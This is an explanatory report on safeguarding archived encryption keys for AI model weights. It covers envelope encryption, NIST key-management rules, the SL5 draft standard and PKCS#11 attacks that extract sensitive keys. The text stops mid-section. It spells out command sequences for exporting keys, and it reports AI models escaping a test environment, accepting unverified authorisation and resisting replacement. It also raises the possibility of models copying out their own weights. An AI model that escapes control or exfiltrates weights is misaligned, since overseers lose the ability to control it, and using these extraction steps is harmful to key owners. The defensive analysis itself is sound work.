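# Safeguards against unauthorised export, copying or restoration of archived keys to AI model weights

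## What an archived model-weight key is and how it can escape

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and some fairly ordinary software can run the model and train it further. Developers keep copies of the weights of models they no longer offer, and the usual way to protect these copies is to encrypt them. Encryption turns a file into ciphertext, which nobody can read without a short secret number called the key. An archived key is one that its owner keeps after its normal period of use to decrypt old ciphertext later.

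A model-weight key is typically 32 bytes of random data used to decrypt a model's encrypted weights. The key contains no part of the model, so a thief can use it to recover the weights only if they also have the ciphertext.

The task is to keep a very small secret accessible to a few authorised people, and no one else, for many years. The standard device for this is the hardware security module (HSM, or simply "module"), which is tamper-resistant and stores keys and uses them internally, so that callers get results but not the keys. Modules come with rules about which keys may leave, how owners make spare copies, and who must approve before an old key goes back into service. AI developers publish little about how they apply such rules to weights, so most of the evidence comes from banks, cloud providers and certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites).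 These organisations face the same technical problem, but an outsider can't assume AI developers handle it with the same care.

### Envelope encryption, followed through one model

Large files call for two layers of keys, an arrangement known as envelope encryption. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, a guide for customers of its key-management service, gives the procedure. Take a retired model of one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, which makes a file of 2 TB. A developer following the guide would archive it like this:

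1. One of the developer's own machines generates a fresh data key, the symmetric key that directly encrypts the file. (With a symmetric key, the same number encrypts and decrypts.) Google Cloud recommends 256 bits, which is 32 bytes.
2. The machine encrypts the 2 TB under the data key, with the standard cipher AES in a mode that also reveals tampering.
3. The machine sends the data key, and only the data key, to the key-management service. The service encrypts ("wraps") it under a wrapping key, which is a key used only to encrypt other keys. The wrapping key never leaves the service.
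4. The developer stores the ciphertext and the wrapped data key together, and erases the plain data key.

To read the file again, someone fetches it and the wrapped data key, sends the wrapped key to the service, gets the plain data key back and uses it to decrypt the 2 TB. The wrapping key stays in the service, but the plain data key is now in the memory of an ordinary computer, so the assurance that "the key never leaves" is true only of the wrapping key.

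Sending a whole 2 TB file to Google Cloud's service instead of using a data key would take about 30 million requests, because the service accepts at most 64 KiB per request. The data key also makes it easier to replace wrapping keys, which Google Cloud advises customers to do regularly and after any suspected incident. The developer can re-wrap the 32-byte data key instead of re-encrypting 2 TB. If nobody re-wraps the data key, the developer has to keep the old wrapping key for as long as the model, which is how a wrapping key usually becomes an archived key.

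A thief also gains much more from a wrapping key than from a data key. Google Cloud recommends a new data key every time a customer writes data, and suggests that one wrapping key can cover all the data keys of a workload. A stolen data key then opens only one file, while a stolen wrapping key opens every model whose wrapped data key the thief can also reach, which may be the entire archive.

Envelope encryption does not require special hardware. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* lists software-protected keys and hardware-protected keys as separate products. If a developer says only that its archive uses envelope encryption, readers therefore cannot tell whether the wrapping key is in a hardware security module.

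### Why a retired model still needs its key

If developers deleted retired models, they could delete the keys too, but at least one developer has promised to keep its models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, announced on 4 November 2025 (Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*), commits the company to keeping the weights of all publicly released Claude models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. Some users value particular old models, researchers want them for comparison, and the company wants to be able to bring past models back. It also cites safety, because some Claude models misbehaved in test scenarios when they faced replacement, and, most speculatively, the possible welfare of the models.

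Anthropic has since repeated the promise and qualified it. In January 2026 the company released a new constitution, a statement of the values and principles on which it trains Claude (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). The constitution allows for extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete weights, and adds that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had already raised the question of what happens to the weights after the company is gone. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, he proposed a commitment that others would take over the weights if it was not yet safe to release them. For an encrypted archive, such a handover means passing the keys to another organisation.

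The archive is growing. By the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 20 retired model versions, eight of them retired after the commitment. When Anthropic retires a model, the public normally loses access while the company keeps the weights internally, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept offering it to paying users, and to developers by request. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

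There is little evidence of similar promises from other companies. In November 2025 Mowshowitz called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs", but this is one close observer's impression, not a survey of Google, Meta or xAI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on 1 May 2025 that his company would keep GPT-4's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. The post, quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*, reads more as a farewell than a policy. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, part of its customer documentation, provides better but indirect evidence. It tells developers that some of them may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which only makes sense if OpenAI keeps the weights of at least some models for some time after shutdown.

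An open-ended promise to preserve model weights makes their encryption key harder to protect. The hardware modules that store keys wear out and manufacturers stop supporting them, so a key that must last for decades has to be moved to new devices several times, and someone could copy it during each move. If the only copy of the key fails, the weights can't be decrypted, and the developer has broken its promise as thoroughly as if it had deleted them. Keeping more copies in more places reduces that risk but makes the key harder to keep secret. Anthropic's commitment does not cover encryption or who holds the keys, so outsiders can't tell how the company settles this trade-off.

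An archived key is no longer in active use, and its owner keeps it only to decrypt old ciphertext. A backup is a second copy of a key still in use, kept in case the first is lost. The US standards institute NIST also draws this distinction in its key-management rules. A key isn't necessarily archived just because its model is retired. Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026, and requests for it on Anthropic's own platforms now fail, so a key that protects its stored weights there is probably archived. Opus 3 is also formally retired but still answers customers, so any key its servers need is in use, and a second copy of that key is a backup. Amazon Bedrock and one of the Google Cloud services set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model can be retired on one platform and running on another. A backup has to be ready within minutes of a failure, but the use of an archived key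 can be delayed for days while several people meet to approve it. A developer that stores both in the same way gives up that delay unnecessarily.

### Export, duplication, restoration and misuse

A key can get out of its owner's control in three ways. The examples that follow are constructed ones.

**Export** here means moving key material out of a module, either in plain form or wrapped under another key. For example, an administrator could create a key whose value she knows, then order the module to wrap the archive's wrapping key under it. She could decrypt the resulting ciphertext on a laptop and then unwrap every data key in the archive without contacting the module again. Whether the module carries out her order depends on the attributes its owner set on the two keys. The log may contain only one entry, which may look like routine work.

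**Duplication** means that a second usable copy of the key exists which the owner did not approve or has lost track of. Many modules can copy keys to one another so that the keys survive if one device breaks. An engineer could add a spare module to the group, let it copy the archive's wrapping key, and take the spare away. A rule against exporting keys in plain form would not prevent this, because the key never appears outside tamper-resistant hardware.

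Duplicates can also arise by accident. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets customers import their own key material into its key-management service. The customer sends the material in encrypted form, a module decrypts it and re-encrypts it under another key, and the service stores the result. If the customer forgets to destroy the original, a second usable copy remains outside the module's protection.

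**Restoration** brings an archived or backed-up key into a module where it can work again. This is a legitimate operation that becomes a failure when someone performs it without authority. Suppose a developer switches off an old module and leaves its backup in a safe. Three years later, a former custodian loads that backup into a second-hand module of the same make. The key is now usable in that module, possibly under the looser access rules that applied on the day of the backup, even though the modules in service have not released or copied anything.

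Unauthorised restoration is hard to recognise because authorised restoration looks identical and may be requested at short notice. OpenAI (2026) recounts that it withdrew the model GPT-4o, heard from paying users that they needed more time with it, and brought it back. That decision concerned access to a service, not the restoration of an archived key, but it shows how quickly a retired model can be wanted again. A custodian who receives a restoration request needs to check who approved it, because its content won't show whether it is authorised.

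Misuse of a key that never leaves its module is a separate problem. An intruder with a stolen password could send an archived model's wrapped data key to the key-management service and get the plain data key back, just as a legitimate user would. Controls on export, cloning and backup would not prevent this, because the wrapping key stays in the module and is never copied.

Misuse of a wrapping key inside the module requires different defences from export or copying of the key. Limits on who may request an unwrap, a second person's approval, and alarms on unusual requests all work against misuse, because the attacker has to return to the module for each data key. Once the owner cancels the stolen password, the attacker gets no further keys. After an export or unauthorised copy, cancelling the password doesn't help because the attacker works offline. The owner can only replace the wrapping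 key, re-encrypt whatever ciphertext they still hold, and hope that nobody copied the old ciphertext earlier.

### Who might take the key

Five kinds of attacker matter for an archived key, and they start from very different positions.

| Attacker | Starts with | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the network | The ability to send commands to the module's interface | Requests an unwrap, or finds a series of permitted commands that adds up to an export |
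| Insider | Genuine credentials, knowledge of procedure, perhaps access to the safe | Clones the key to a spare module, or restores an old backup |
| Supplier or cloud operator | Control over the module's manufacture, software or daily running | Changes the software, or copies keys that the service stores in encrypted form |
| Thief of the device | The module or a backup medium, and plenty of time | Attacks the hardware, or loads the backup into another module |
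| AI agent with valid credentials | Permissions that somebody granted it for routine work | Makes the same requests as an insider, on its own initiative or on an outsider's instructions |

A cloud operator's control over a customer's keys depends on the product the customer chooses. Under Google Cloud's default encryption, Google generates and manages the keys, and customers have no access to them. Customers who pay for hardware security modules get control over their keys, but Google still manages the hardware, which Google Cloud's *Protect your keys with Cloud HSM* presents as a convenience. The same text promises strict isolation from other tenants and services, but a developer worried about Google's own administrators needs separate evidence that the keys are isolated from them.

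The AI agent is the newest item on the list. Software has long held credentials, but a conventional script makes only the requests that someone wrote into it. An agent chooses its own steps and can be persuaded to take others. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs* reports that Anthropic's own safety assessment found Mythos 5.1 more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, though less likely than earlier models to ignore constraints. An outsider could use such a claim to get an agent to request an unwrap.

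Another motive is an aversion to being replaced, which Anthropic says some Claude models displayed in tests. A model with that aversion might try to copy or restore archived weights if it had the means. The test scenarios were fictional, however, and it is conjecture that such a model would attack a key archive. Denying agents standing permission to use archived keys is still an easy precaution, because people need the keys so rarely that no agent has a good reason to hold that permission.

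### Two terabytes and 32 bytes

Some defences of model weights rely on the weights being large. If the network that holds them can send data out only slowly, a thief needs a long time to extract them, which gives defenders more time to notice. The draft of SL5, a proposed security standard for the most sensitive AI systems, includes limits on outgoing bandwidth.

A slow connection delays the theft of model weights far more than the theft of their key. One trillion parameters at two bytes each make 2 × 10¹² bytes, which take 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days, to transfer at 1 MB per second. A 32-byte key takes 32 microseconds at the same rate, ignoring network overhead. To make the key as slow to steal as the weights, the defenders would have to limit the connection to one byte every 17 hours. Even that would not help much, since an insider can copy the key onto paper as 64 hexadecimal characters.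 Splitting the model into a thousand files, each with its own data key, changes little, because the thousand keys total 32 kB and take about a thirtieth of a second to transfer.

Bandwidth limits therefore protect weights but not keys. They still help against a thief who has the key if every copy of the ciphertext is behind the same limit, because the ciphertext is as large as the weights and also takes 23 days to export. Archives tend not to meet this condition, because people encrypt files so that they can store them cheaply with an outside storage company or on disks in another building. Anyone who can collect the ciphertext there bypasses the limit.

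The remedy is to store the key and ciphertext apart, so that no single account, building or supplier gives access to both. Google Cloud's advice to keep the data key near the data is compatible with this, because it concerns the wrapped data key, which is useless without the wrapping key. Only the wrapping key needs to be stored elsewhere. If a developer keeps its ciphertext in a provider's storage and its wrapping key in the same provider's key service, most outsiders who reach one will not reach the other, but one operator still holds both. Google Cloud's service can also wrap keys for data that customers store with other providers or on their own premises, which would leave the ciphertext and wrapping key with different organisations.

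The wrapping key has to be kept separate from the ciphertext and the wrapped data key for as long as it exists, because a thief can take them at different times. Someone could copy the ciphertext and the wrapped data key today and obtain the wrapping key ten years later. Replacing the wrapping key or re-encrypting the originals in the meantime does not protect that copy, which still opens under the old key. An old wrapping key can therefore still be worth stealing even if it protects nothing in the current archive. Once a thief has decrypted the weights, the developer cannot revoke or update them. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the same reason for not releasing the weights of the most capable models.

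## Published requirements and what AI developers disclose

A wrapping key that can still open stolen ciphertext needs protection for as long as the weights matter. NIST publishes detailed rules for keeping a key that long, which it writes for federal agencies and private companies may adopt voluntarily. The newest version is a draft sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), usually cited as SP 800-57 Part 1. The comment period ended on 5 February 2026, and no final version seems to have followed, so the fifth revision, published on 4 May 2020, is probably still current. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, also advises following the fifth revision for now in its undated guide *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*

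NIST uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the measures that would do most to protect an archived key are only recommended.

### Three permitted ways to store a key

Barker and Barker require one of three protections for any secret key in storage, and they leave the choice to its owner:

1. The owner encrypts the key, using a cryptographic module validated under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such modules.
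2. The owner keeps the key inside a validated module, at a security level that matches the sensitivity of the data.
3. The owner puts the key in secure storage with controlled access, such as a safe.

NIST's term "cryptographic module" covers software as well as hardware security modules. At the lowest of the standard's four levels, a validated program can run on an ordinary computer, so an AI developer could meet the requirement without special hardware. If the developer encrypts the key, the key used to encrypt it also needs to be stored. However many layers of encryption the developer adds, the last key has to be kept in a validated module or a safe.

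A key kept in a safe may be printed on paper unencrypted. Barker and Barker advise against this and recommend that no human see an unencrypted key. They mention splitting a printed key into components or having two people handle it, but require neither. A key printed as 64 hexadecimal characters and kept in a safe that one manager can open alone would satisfy the storage rule.

Under the draft, any access to an unencrypted key must also be traceable to the person, device or program that had it, and logs should record every access to a key, including failed attempts. For a safe, though, the log is at best a register or a door sensor, which can show when the manager opened the safe but not whether she photographed the sheet inside.

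The rules for hardware security modules are stricter in that a key leaving the module must be encrypted at an appropriate strength. An administrator who wraps the archive's key under another key whose value she knows may comply with this rule, since the archive's key leaves in encrypted form. Her request may still break the general rule that a key-management system must check each request against what the person is authorised to do. But the passage on modules doesn't specify who may choose the wrapping key, or require that some keys never leave the module. A developer that wants either rule has to write it into its own policy and configure its modules to enforce it.

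For customers of cloud services, Barker and Barker recommend modules that support three arrangements, all of which begin with a key that the customer generates in its own module:

- **Bring your own key.** The customer sends the key to the cloud provider in protected form, and the provider stores it.
- **Double key encryption.** The provider encrypts the customer's key a second time before storing it, so that nobody can use the key without both layers.
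- **Hold your own key.** The customer keeps the key and sends the provider only encrypted data.

Of these, holding one's own key best fits a weight archive, because different organisations then hold the ciphertext and the key. Barker and Barker do not rank the three options, so a developer could follow the recommendation and still store the ciphertext and key with one provider.

### Backups and archives

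Many keys have a fixed working life. Barker and Barker set a limit of about two years for a key that authorises access, but no such limit for a key used to wrap stored keys. Its owner should stop using it to wrap new keys after wrapping a certain number, but may continue unwrapping old ones until nobody needs them. A key that protects a retired model can therefore remain in legitimate use for as long as the company keeps its promise to preserve the model.

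Backups of wrapping keys are allowed but not required. Barker and Barker think it may be better not to make one if the owner could manage without it, since every copy is another thing that could be stolen. Once a key has left normal operation, the owner "should" remove it from backup storage, and on removal "shall" destroy all traces of it there. A developer that followed this advice would leave no old backup for a former custodian to restore. The weak point is that the removal itself is only recommended.

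The requirements for an archive are more specific:

- The owner must store archived keys separately from operational data, and should keep several copies in physically separate places.
- The archive needs strong access control that admits only authorised people and systems.
- A trusted party must maintain it. This can be the key's owner or an outside organisation, so the rule leaves room for the handover that Mowshowitz proposed in case an AI developer ceases to exist.
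- The owner must protect the archived keys against undetected changes as well as against disclosure.

Barker and Barker also let archives and backups overlap. They suggest it may be prudent to archive a key on the day it enters service, and they allow the same storage medium to hold both archived and backup copies. Archiving early guards against losing the key, because the archive copy already exists if the working one fails. But a developer that archives keys on the first day and keeps them on the same medium as backups gives up the delay that an archived key can provide.

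Owners usually keep archived keys confidential by encrypting them under another key that they use only for the archive. Barker and Barker recommend designing systems so that the loss of one key exposes as little data as possible, though they set no maximum. They list a key that protects many stored keys among those whose loss is hardest to recover from. A developer could apply the principle by giving each retired model its own wrapping key and keeping those keys in separate modules, though it would then have more devices and custodians to manage.

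An archive can also fail because a copy decays without anyone noticing. Barker and Barker recommend periodic checks on each copy and describe two cryptographic methods. The owner can compute a short authentication code over the key when storing it, then recompute the code later and compare the two. Or the owner can use the key on data whose decrypted form is known. A module can do the second check internally, so nobody has to see the key, but a key in a safe has to be taken out for each check. The draft sets no interval for checks and leaves the owner to weigh the risk of decay against the risk of handling the key.

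The choice of medium affects how often such checks matter. According to Barker and Barker, flash drives may physically last 10 to 100 years, but they can lose data if left without power for long, or fail suddenly because of a faulty controller. Barker and Barker recommend more reliable media for long-term keys. Smart cards also have a limited lifetime, and anything important on them needs a copy elsewhere.

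### Restoring and destroying a key

NIST calls restoration "key recovery". Suppose a developer needs to read the weights of a model it retired five years ago, and no longer uses the old wrapping key to wrap new keys. Under the draft, its staff may recover the old key to unwrap the model's data key, but must not use it to encrypt anything new. When they finish, they must immediately erase the wrapping key from the system they loaded it into, while the archive copy stays in place. If the developer wants to put the model back into service and protect a new copy of the weights, it needs a new wrapping key.

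This rule limits how long a restored key is exposed, but it doesn't help a custodian decide whether to restore the key. Barker and Barker leave that to a written policy, and set no minimum number of approvers or waiting period for an archive. They do require recovery systems used by the US federal government to verify the source of each request, release only what the requester asked for and is authorised to have, and keep an audit trail that nobody can modify. The trail should record the event, when it happened, who caused it and whether it succeeded, and must never contain the recovered keys. AI developers could adopt these requirements, which would be a sensible minimum for a weight archive.

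Barker and Barker allow the owner of a stolen key to keep decrypting old data with it if the risk is acceptable, but not to encrypt new data. A developer that discovers a theft can therefore still open its own archive and re-encrypt the weights under new keys, but the thief can still decrypt any copy they have of the old ciphertext.

Owners must destroy every copy of a secret key as soon as they no longer need it, leaving no recoverable trace. Ordinary deletion may not be enough, and a key stored in one place in memory for a long time can leave a physical imprint there. Knowing where all the copies are is harder. Barker and Barker require an inventory of all long-term keys, which lists identifiers and includes the secret keys themselves only if it also serves as the backup or archive. They also suggest recording who shares each key. Some of these records are worth keeping after a key is destroyed,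 because a missed copy may turn up later and the owner will need to know what it opens.

A company that has promised to preserve its models may still need to destroy keys, for example when it replaces its modules or receives a legal order to delete certain weights. For large collections of encrypted keys, Barker and Barker suggest destroying the key that unwraps them instead of erasing each one. In a weight archive, this would make the wrapped data keys unusable and the terabytes they protect unreadable. It works only if no other copy of the wrapping key or of the plain data keys survives, so if the company's inventory misses a copy, its report of the deletion would be false.

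### The SL5 draft

The rules written for AI developers are stricter about buildings and staff but less detailed about keys. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what it would take to withstand the world's most capable attackers, whose operations are comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with state support and up to $1 billion. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The standard's authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

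Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is deliberately incomplete. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip designs and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and they expect developers to take most other controls from existing government baselines. SP 800-53 includes a control for establishing and managing cryptographic keys, SC-12, but the draft has no section on it and mentions it only once, in a rule about signing software. Key management may be missing only because it does not take years to prepare, but for now developers have to look elsewhere for guidance on archiving keys.

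The draft does address key storage under another entry, SC-28(3). NIST's catalogue lets an organisation choose between safeguards it defines itself and a key store protected by hardware, and Thiergart and colleagues choose hardware. Their explanation covers only the protection of weights in use. It requires AI accelerators, the chips that run the models, to have a dedicated secure component for the keys that encrypt their data and prove their identity. The server around the chip must have no access to these keys. It is unclear whether the hardware requirement also applies to the custodian of an archived wrapping key. If it does, it would rule out the sheet of paper in the safe.

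A rule on dual authorisation, AC-3(2), is more directly relevant to archives. It requires two authorised people to approve certain sensitive operations, and Thiergart and colleagues want developers to pay special attention to operations on protected models and the keys that protect them. At least one approver of any operation on weights must hold the highest of five staff clearance levels. The developer re-screens staff at that level every 13 months, and they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. The rule also calls for technical enforcement, such as splitting a secret so that neither person holds all of it. An insider could then not restore a key alone, and a former insider would at least be bound by an agreement. But the developer still decides which operations need two people, and could leave out routine backups.

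The limit on outgoing bandwidth, SC-7(10), explicitly assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the protected area. Where this does not hold, the requirements call for other controls. A 32-byte key does not meet the condition. The requirements also recommend monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic, but a key is short enough to pass as part of an ordinary response.

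The same limit creates new encrypted copies of the weights. Each protected area, which the draft calls a Weight Enclave, must be in a single building, and enclaves may not be connected directly by network. To move a 2 TB model between enclaves, staff have to carry it on encrypted disks. Each disk is a complete copy of the ciphertext outside both enclaves, and its key also has to reach the destination. Thiergart and colleagues require physical safeguards for the disks but don't specify how to send the key or who should destroy it afterwards. If a developer keeps a disk as a spare, it becomes an archive of the weights, perhaps unintentionally.

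The draft may also not cover retired models. Its main protections apply to "covered models", frontier models above capability thresholds that the developer designates. A five-year-old model may no longer count as frontier, and a developer could reasonably drop it from the list to save money. The two-person rule for that model's key may then no longer apply. This saving makes sense if nobody would bother to steal the weights, but not if a thief could still train the old model for a harmful purpose.

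Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to copy themselves out as insider threats, but this version contains no measures specific to them. The two-person rule should help against such models if both approvers must be human. It would help much less if a developer let an agent prepare the requests and the approvers got used to approving them without checking.

### What a developer would have to disclose

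Neither document requires a private company to publish how it keeps its keys, and Anthropic's preservation commitment doesn't mention the subject either. Thiergart and colleagues thank several security staff at AI developers, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but note that the thanks do not imply endorsement of everything in the draft. The acknowledgements are fair evidence that people responsible for security at both companies know of these proposals, but not that either company follows them.

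Barker and Barker list nine questions that an organisation's key-recovery policy should answer. These questions are useful for measuring what is missing. The table applies them to a weight archive, giving a hypothetical answer to each and a record that would help show whether the developer does what it promises.

| Question for the policy | Example of an informative answer | Record of practice |
|---|---|---|
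| Which keys does the developer save? | One wrapping key for each retired model | Key inventory |
| How and where does it save them? | In hardware modules at two sites, neither of which holds the ciphertext | List of devices and media, checked on site |
| Who is responsible for protecting them? | A custody team that does not run the models | Current list of access rights |
| Who may recover a key, and when? | Two named officers together, for a stated purpose | Signed requests, matched to module logs |
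| Who may change the policy? | A committee of the board | Dated versions with approvals |
| Which events does the system log? | Every request, including refused ones | The logs themselves |
| What happens when an old key becomes too weak? | Staff re-encrypt the weights under a stronger one | Record of the last replacement |
| Who learns of a recovery? | The head of security, on the same day | Copies of the notices |
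| What happens after a compromise? | Staff replace the key and trace all copies of the ciphertext | Report of an exercise or incident |

A developer has good reason to keep some of these answers private, such as the addresses of the sites and the names of the officers, because they would help a thief. There is less obvious harm in disclosing that an archive uses hardware modules, that a restoration needs two approvers, or that an outside auditor has checked both. A developer could show the sensitive details to the auditor in confidence and publish the rest.

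Even a complete set of answers would be evidence only of intent. A policy can require two approvers while the module accepts one, perhaps because an engineer changed a setting during an emergency and forgot to change it back. Barker and Barker allow for this gap by recommending three kinds of audit. One compares plans and procedures with the policy and confirms that the controls are in place. Another reassesses whether the protective mechanisms are still strong enough against new attacks. The third, which is the most frequent, reviews what people and systems have done, normally from the logs. The draft lets the organisation decide how often to carry out each audit, and its passage on audits does not require an outside auditor.

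The SL5 draft has a similar weakness in a more demanding setting. Its building rules come from the US government's standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, but the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the site. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It is even more doubtful for an archived key, because years may pass without a legitimate restoration that would show whether the controls work.

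## Formal analysis of export rules in hardware security modules

NIST leaves developers to decide which keys may leave a hardware module, so each developer has to turn its policy into settings that the module can enforce. The most popular standard interface for this is PKCS#11, first proposed in 1995. Programs use its commands to create, use, export and import keys in cryptographic devices.

PKCS#11 has a design flaw that researchers have known about for more than twenty years. On a carelessly configured module, anyone who can log in as an ordinary user can extract a protected key with two permitted commands. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) proposes five configuration rules to prevent this, with a machine-checked proof that they work. The proof covers every sequence of commands in the formal model, which testing can't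 do. But it depends on its assumptions, several of which matter for an archive.

### Handles and attributes

A program that uses PKCS#11 refers to keys inside the module by handles, which reveal nothing about the keys' values. To decrypt a ciphertext, the program sends it with a key's handle, and the module returns the plaintext. To export a key, the program sends the handles of that key and the key that will wrap it, and the module returns the wrapped key. To import a wrapped key, the program sends it with the wrapping key's handle, and the module decrypts it internally and returns a new handle.

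Before carrying out a command, the module checks the attributes of the keys involved. Most attributes are yes-or-no settings. The table follows the *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025), a draft from OASIS, the standards consortium that has maintained PKCS#11 since 2012.

| Attribute | Meaning when set | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Nobody can read the key's value in plain form | Nobody can unset it |
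| Extractable | The key may leave the module in wrapped form | Nobody can set it again once it is unset |
| Wrap | The key may wrap other keys for export | Users, in either direction |
| Unwrap | The key may unwrap other keys on import | Users, in either direction |
| Encrypt | The key may encrypt data | Users, in either direction |
| Decrypt | The key may decrypt data | Users, in either direction |
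| Trusted | The key may wrap keys that accept only a trusted wrapping key | Only the security officer can set it |
| Wrap-with-trusted | The key may leave only under a trusted wrapping key | Nobody can unset it |

The security officer is an administrative account that sets up the module and its users. Everyone else logs in as a normal user.

The permanent settings all restrict a key further, so an intruder can't loosen them and an owner can't undo a mistake. If a developer creates the only copy of an archive's wrapping key as non-extractable, and the module has no other way to copy keys, the archive becomes unreadable when the module fails.

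By default, new secret keys have neither the sensitive nor the wrap-with-trusted attribute set, and the default for extractable depends on the device. A developer who does not specify these attributes may therefore get a key that any logged-in program can read. Marking the key sensitive later does not protect it if someone has already read it. For this reason, modules also record whether a key has always been sensitive and whether it has never been extractable, and callers cannot set either record.

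It is less clear whether an owner can add wrap-with-trusted to an existing key. When someone testing many devices raised the question in February 2021, a member of OASIS's technical committee acknowledged that the standard was unclear on this point and postponed the necessary work to version 3.2. In the April 2025 draft, OASIS marks sensitive and extractable as changeable after a key's creation but does not mark wrap-with-trusted this way. It is safest to set wrap-with-trusted when generating the key.

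### How a sensitive key leaks

The value of a sensitive key can get out of the module even while the key's "sensitive" attribute stays set. The latest official guidance, OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025), encourages the belief that it can't. The guide describes rogue programs that capture a user's PIN or alter commands on their way to the module, then says such attacks can't compromise sensitive keys because "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive".

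Clulow (2003) showed how. Suppose that handle h₁ refers to key k₁, which is sensitive and extractable, and that handle h₂ refers to key k₂, which has both wrap and decrypt set. Write E(k₂, k₁) for k₁ encrypted under k₂. The attacker sends two commands:

1. Wrap(h₁, h₂) → E(k₂, k₁)
2. Decrypt(E(k₂, k₁), h₂) → k₁

The module permits both commands because k₁ may be exported in wrapped form and k₂ may decrypt data. The module cannot distinguish a wrapped key from other ciphertext, so it decrypts k₁ and returns it in plaintext. The attacker doesn't need to find a suitable k₂, since a normal user can create one with both the wrap and decrypt attributes set.

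The mirror image of this attack uses a key with encrypt and unwrap set. The attacker picks a key k_A whose value they know and gets it into the module as a wrapping key:

1. Encrypt(k_A, h₂) → E(k₂, k_A)
2. Unwrap(E(k₂, k_A), h₂) → h₃, with wrap set
3. Wrap(h₁, h₃) → E(k_A, k₁)

The attacker then decrypts the last result on their own computer. If the module accepts keys in plain form, the attacker can skip the first two steps and import k_A directly. An administrator could use either route to export an archive's wrapping key under a key whose value they know.

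Focardi and Luccio criticised the sentence about sensitive keys that appeared in the 2014 edition of the usage guide, but OASIS kept it in the 2025 edition. The new edition's security chapter warns about an attack on an old form of padding but does not mention wrap-then-decrypt. A developer that relied only on official guidance could easily configure a module that leaks its keys.

### Why a ban on conflicting attributes fails

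The module can stop the simplest form of the attacks by refusing any key that has both wrap and decrypt set, or both unwrap and encrypt. But an attacker could still use k₂ to wrap k₁, then unset wrap on k₂, set decrypt and decrypt the result, because k₂ would never have both attributes set at once.

The standard provides a way to freeze a key's attributes. According to OASIS, an owner can mark a key as neither modifiable nor copyable, which prevents later changes to its permitted uses. But attributes belong to a handle, and one key can have several handles. Suppose the attacker holds a wrapped copy of k₂, called b, which the module can unwrap with a key at handle h₀. Whoever unwraps a key can specify the attributes of the new copy, so the attacker unwraps b twice:

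1. Unwrap(b, h₀) → h₂, with wrap set
2. Unwrap(b, h₀) → h₂′, with decrypt set
3. Wrap(h₁, h₂) → E(k₂, k₁)
4. Decrypt(E(k₂, k₁), h₂′) → k₁

Neither handle has conflicting attributes, and freezing both would make no difference. The module could detect the conflict only by recognising that h₂ and h₂′ refer to the same key. PKCS#11 offers a three-byte fingerprint, the check value, which is the same for identical keys, but modules need not support it, and a program can suppress it when creating a key.

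Comparing the keys within one module would still not be enough, because the two copies of k₂ may be in different devices. An attacker could wrap k₁ with k₂ in a module where k₂ may only wrap, then decrypt the wrapped key in another where k₂ may only decrypt. An archive that keeps its key in several modules is particularly exposed.

Some manufacturers disable key wrapping or replace it with commands of their own. Focardi and Luccio object that this breaks compatibility with existing programs, that outside researchers can't examine undocumented commands, and that cloud customers usually have to accept the standard interface. Compatibility matters less for an archive because few programs need to use its module, so a developer that owns the hardware could disable exports once it has made its approved copies.

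### Three roles and five rules

The standard's own defence is wrap-with-trusted. If an owner sets this attribute on k₁, the module wraps k₁ only under keys that the security officer has marked as trusted. Focardi and Luccio date the attribute to version 2.20 in some passages and to version 2.40 in others. Version 2.20 is almost certainly correct, because they cite a 2011 analysis of the attribute and OASIS (2015) did not approve version 2.40 until 14 April 2015.

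In that analysis, Fröschle and Sommer found that keys with wrap-with-trusted set were secure if trusted keys had a fixed, predetermined set of attributes. Later researchers extended the result to other configurations, but they too assumed that attributes never change, while real modules let users change many of them. Focardi and Luccio drop this assumption and restrict only the people who manage trusted keys. Their scheme has three roles:

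- **Normal users** are the accounts that everyday programs use. They have access to every ordinary command, and the attacker may control all of them.
- **Key managers** generate the keys that will become trusted. To the module, a key manager is just another normal user, but no production program may have its credentials.
- **The security officer** marks keys as trusted, and its credentials also stay out of production programs.

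The scheme requires one form of access control. Whoever creates a key owns it, and other users may use the key but not change its attributes. Otherwise, an attacker could set the decrypt attribute on a trusted key.

In the five rules, a "candidate key" is a key that a key manager creates for the security officer to mark as trusted.

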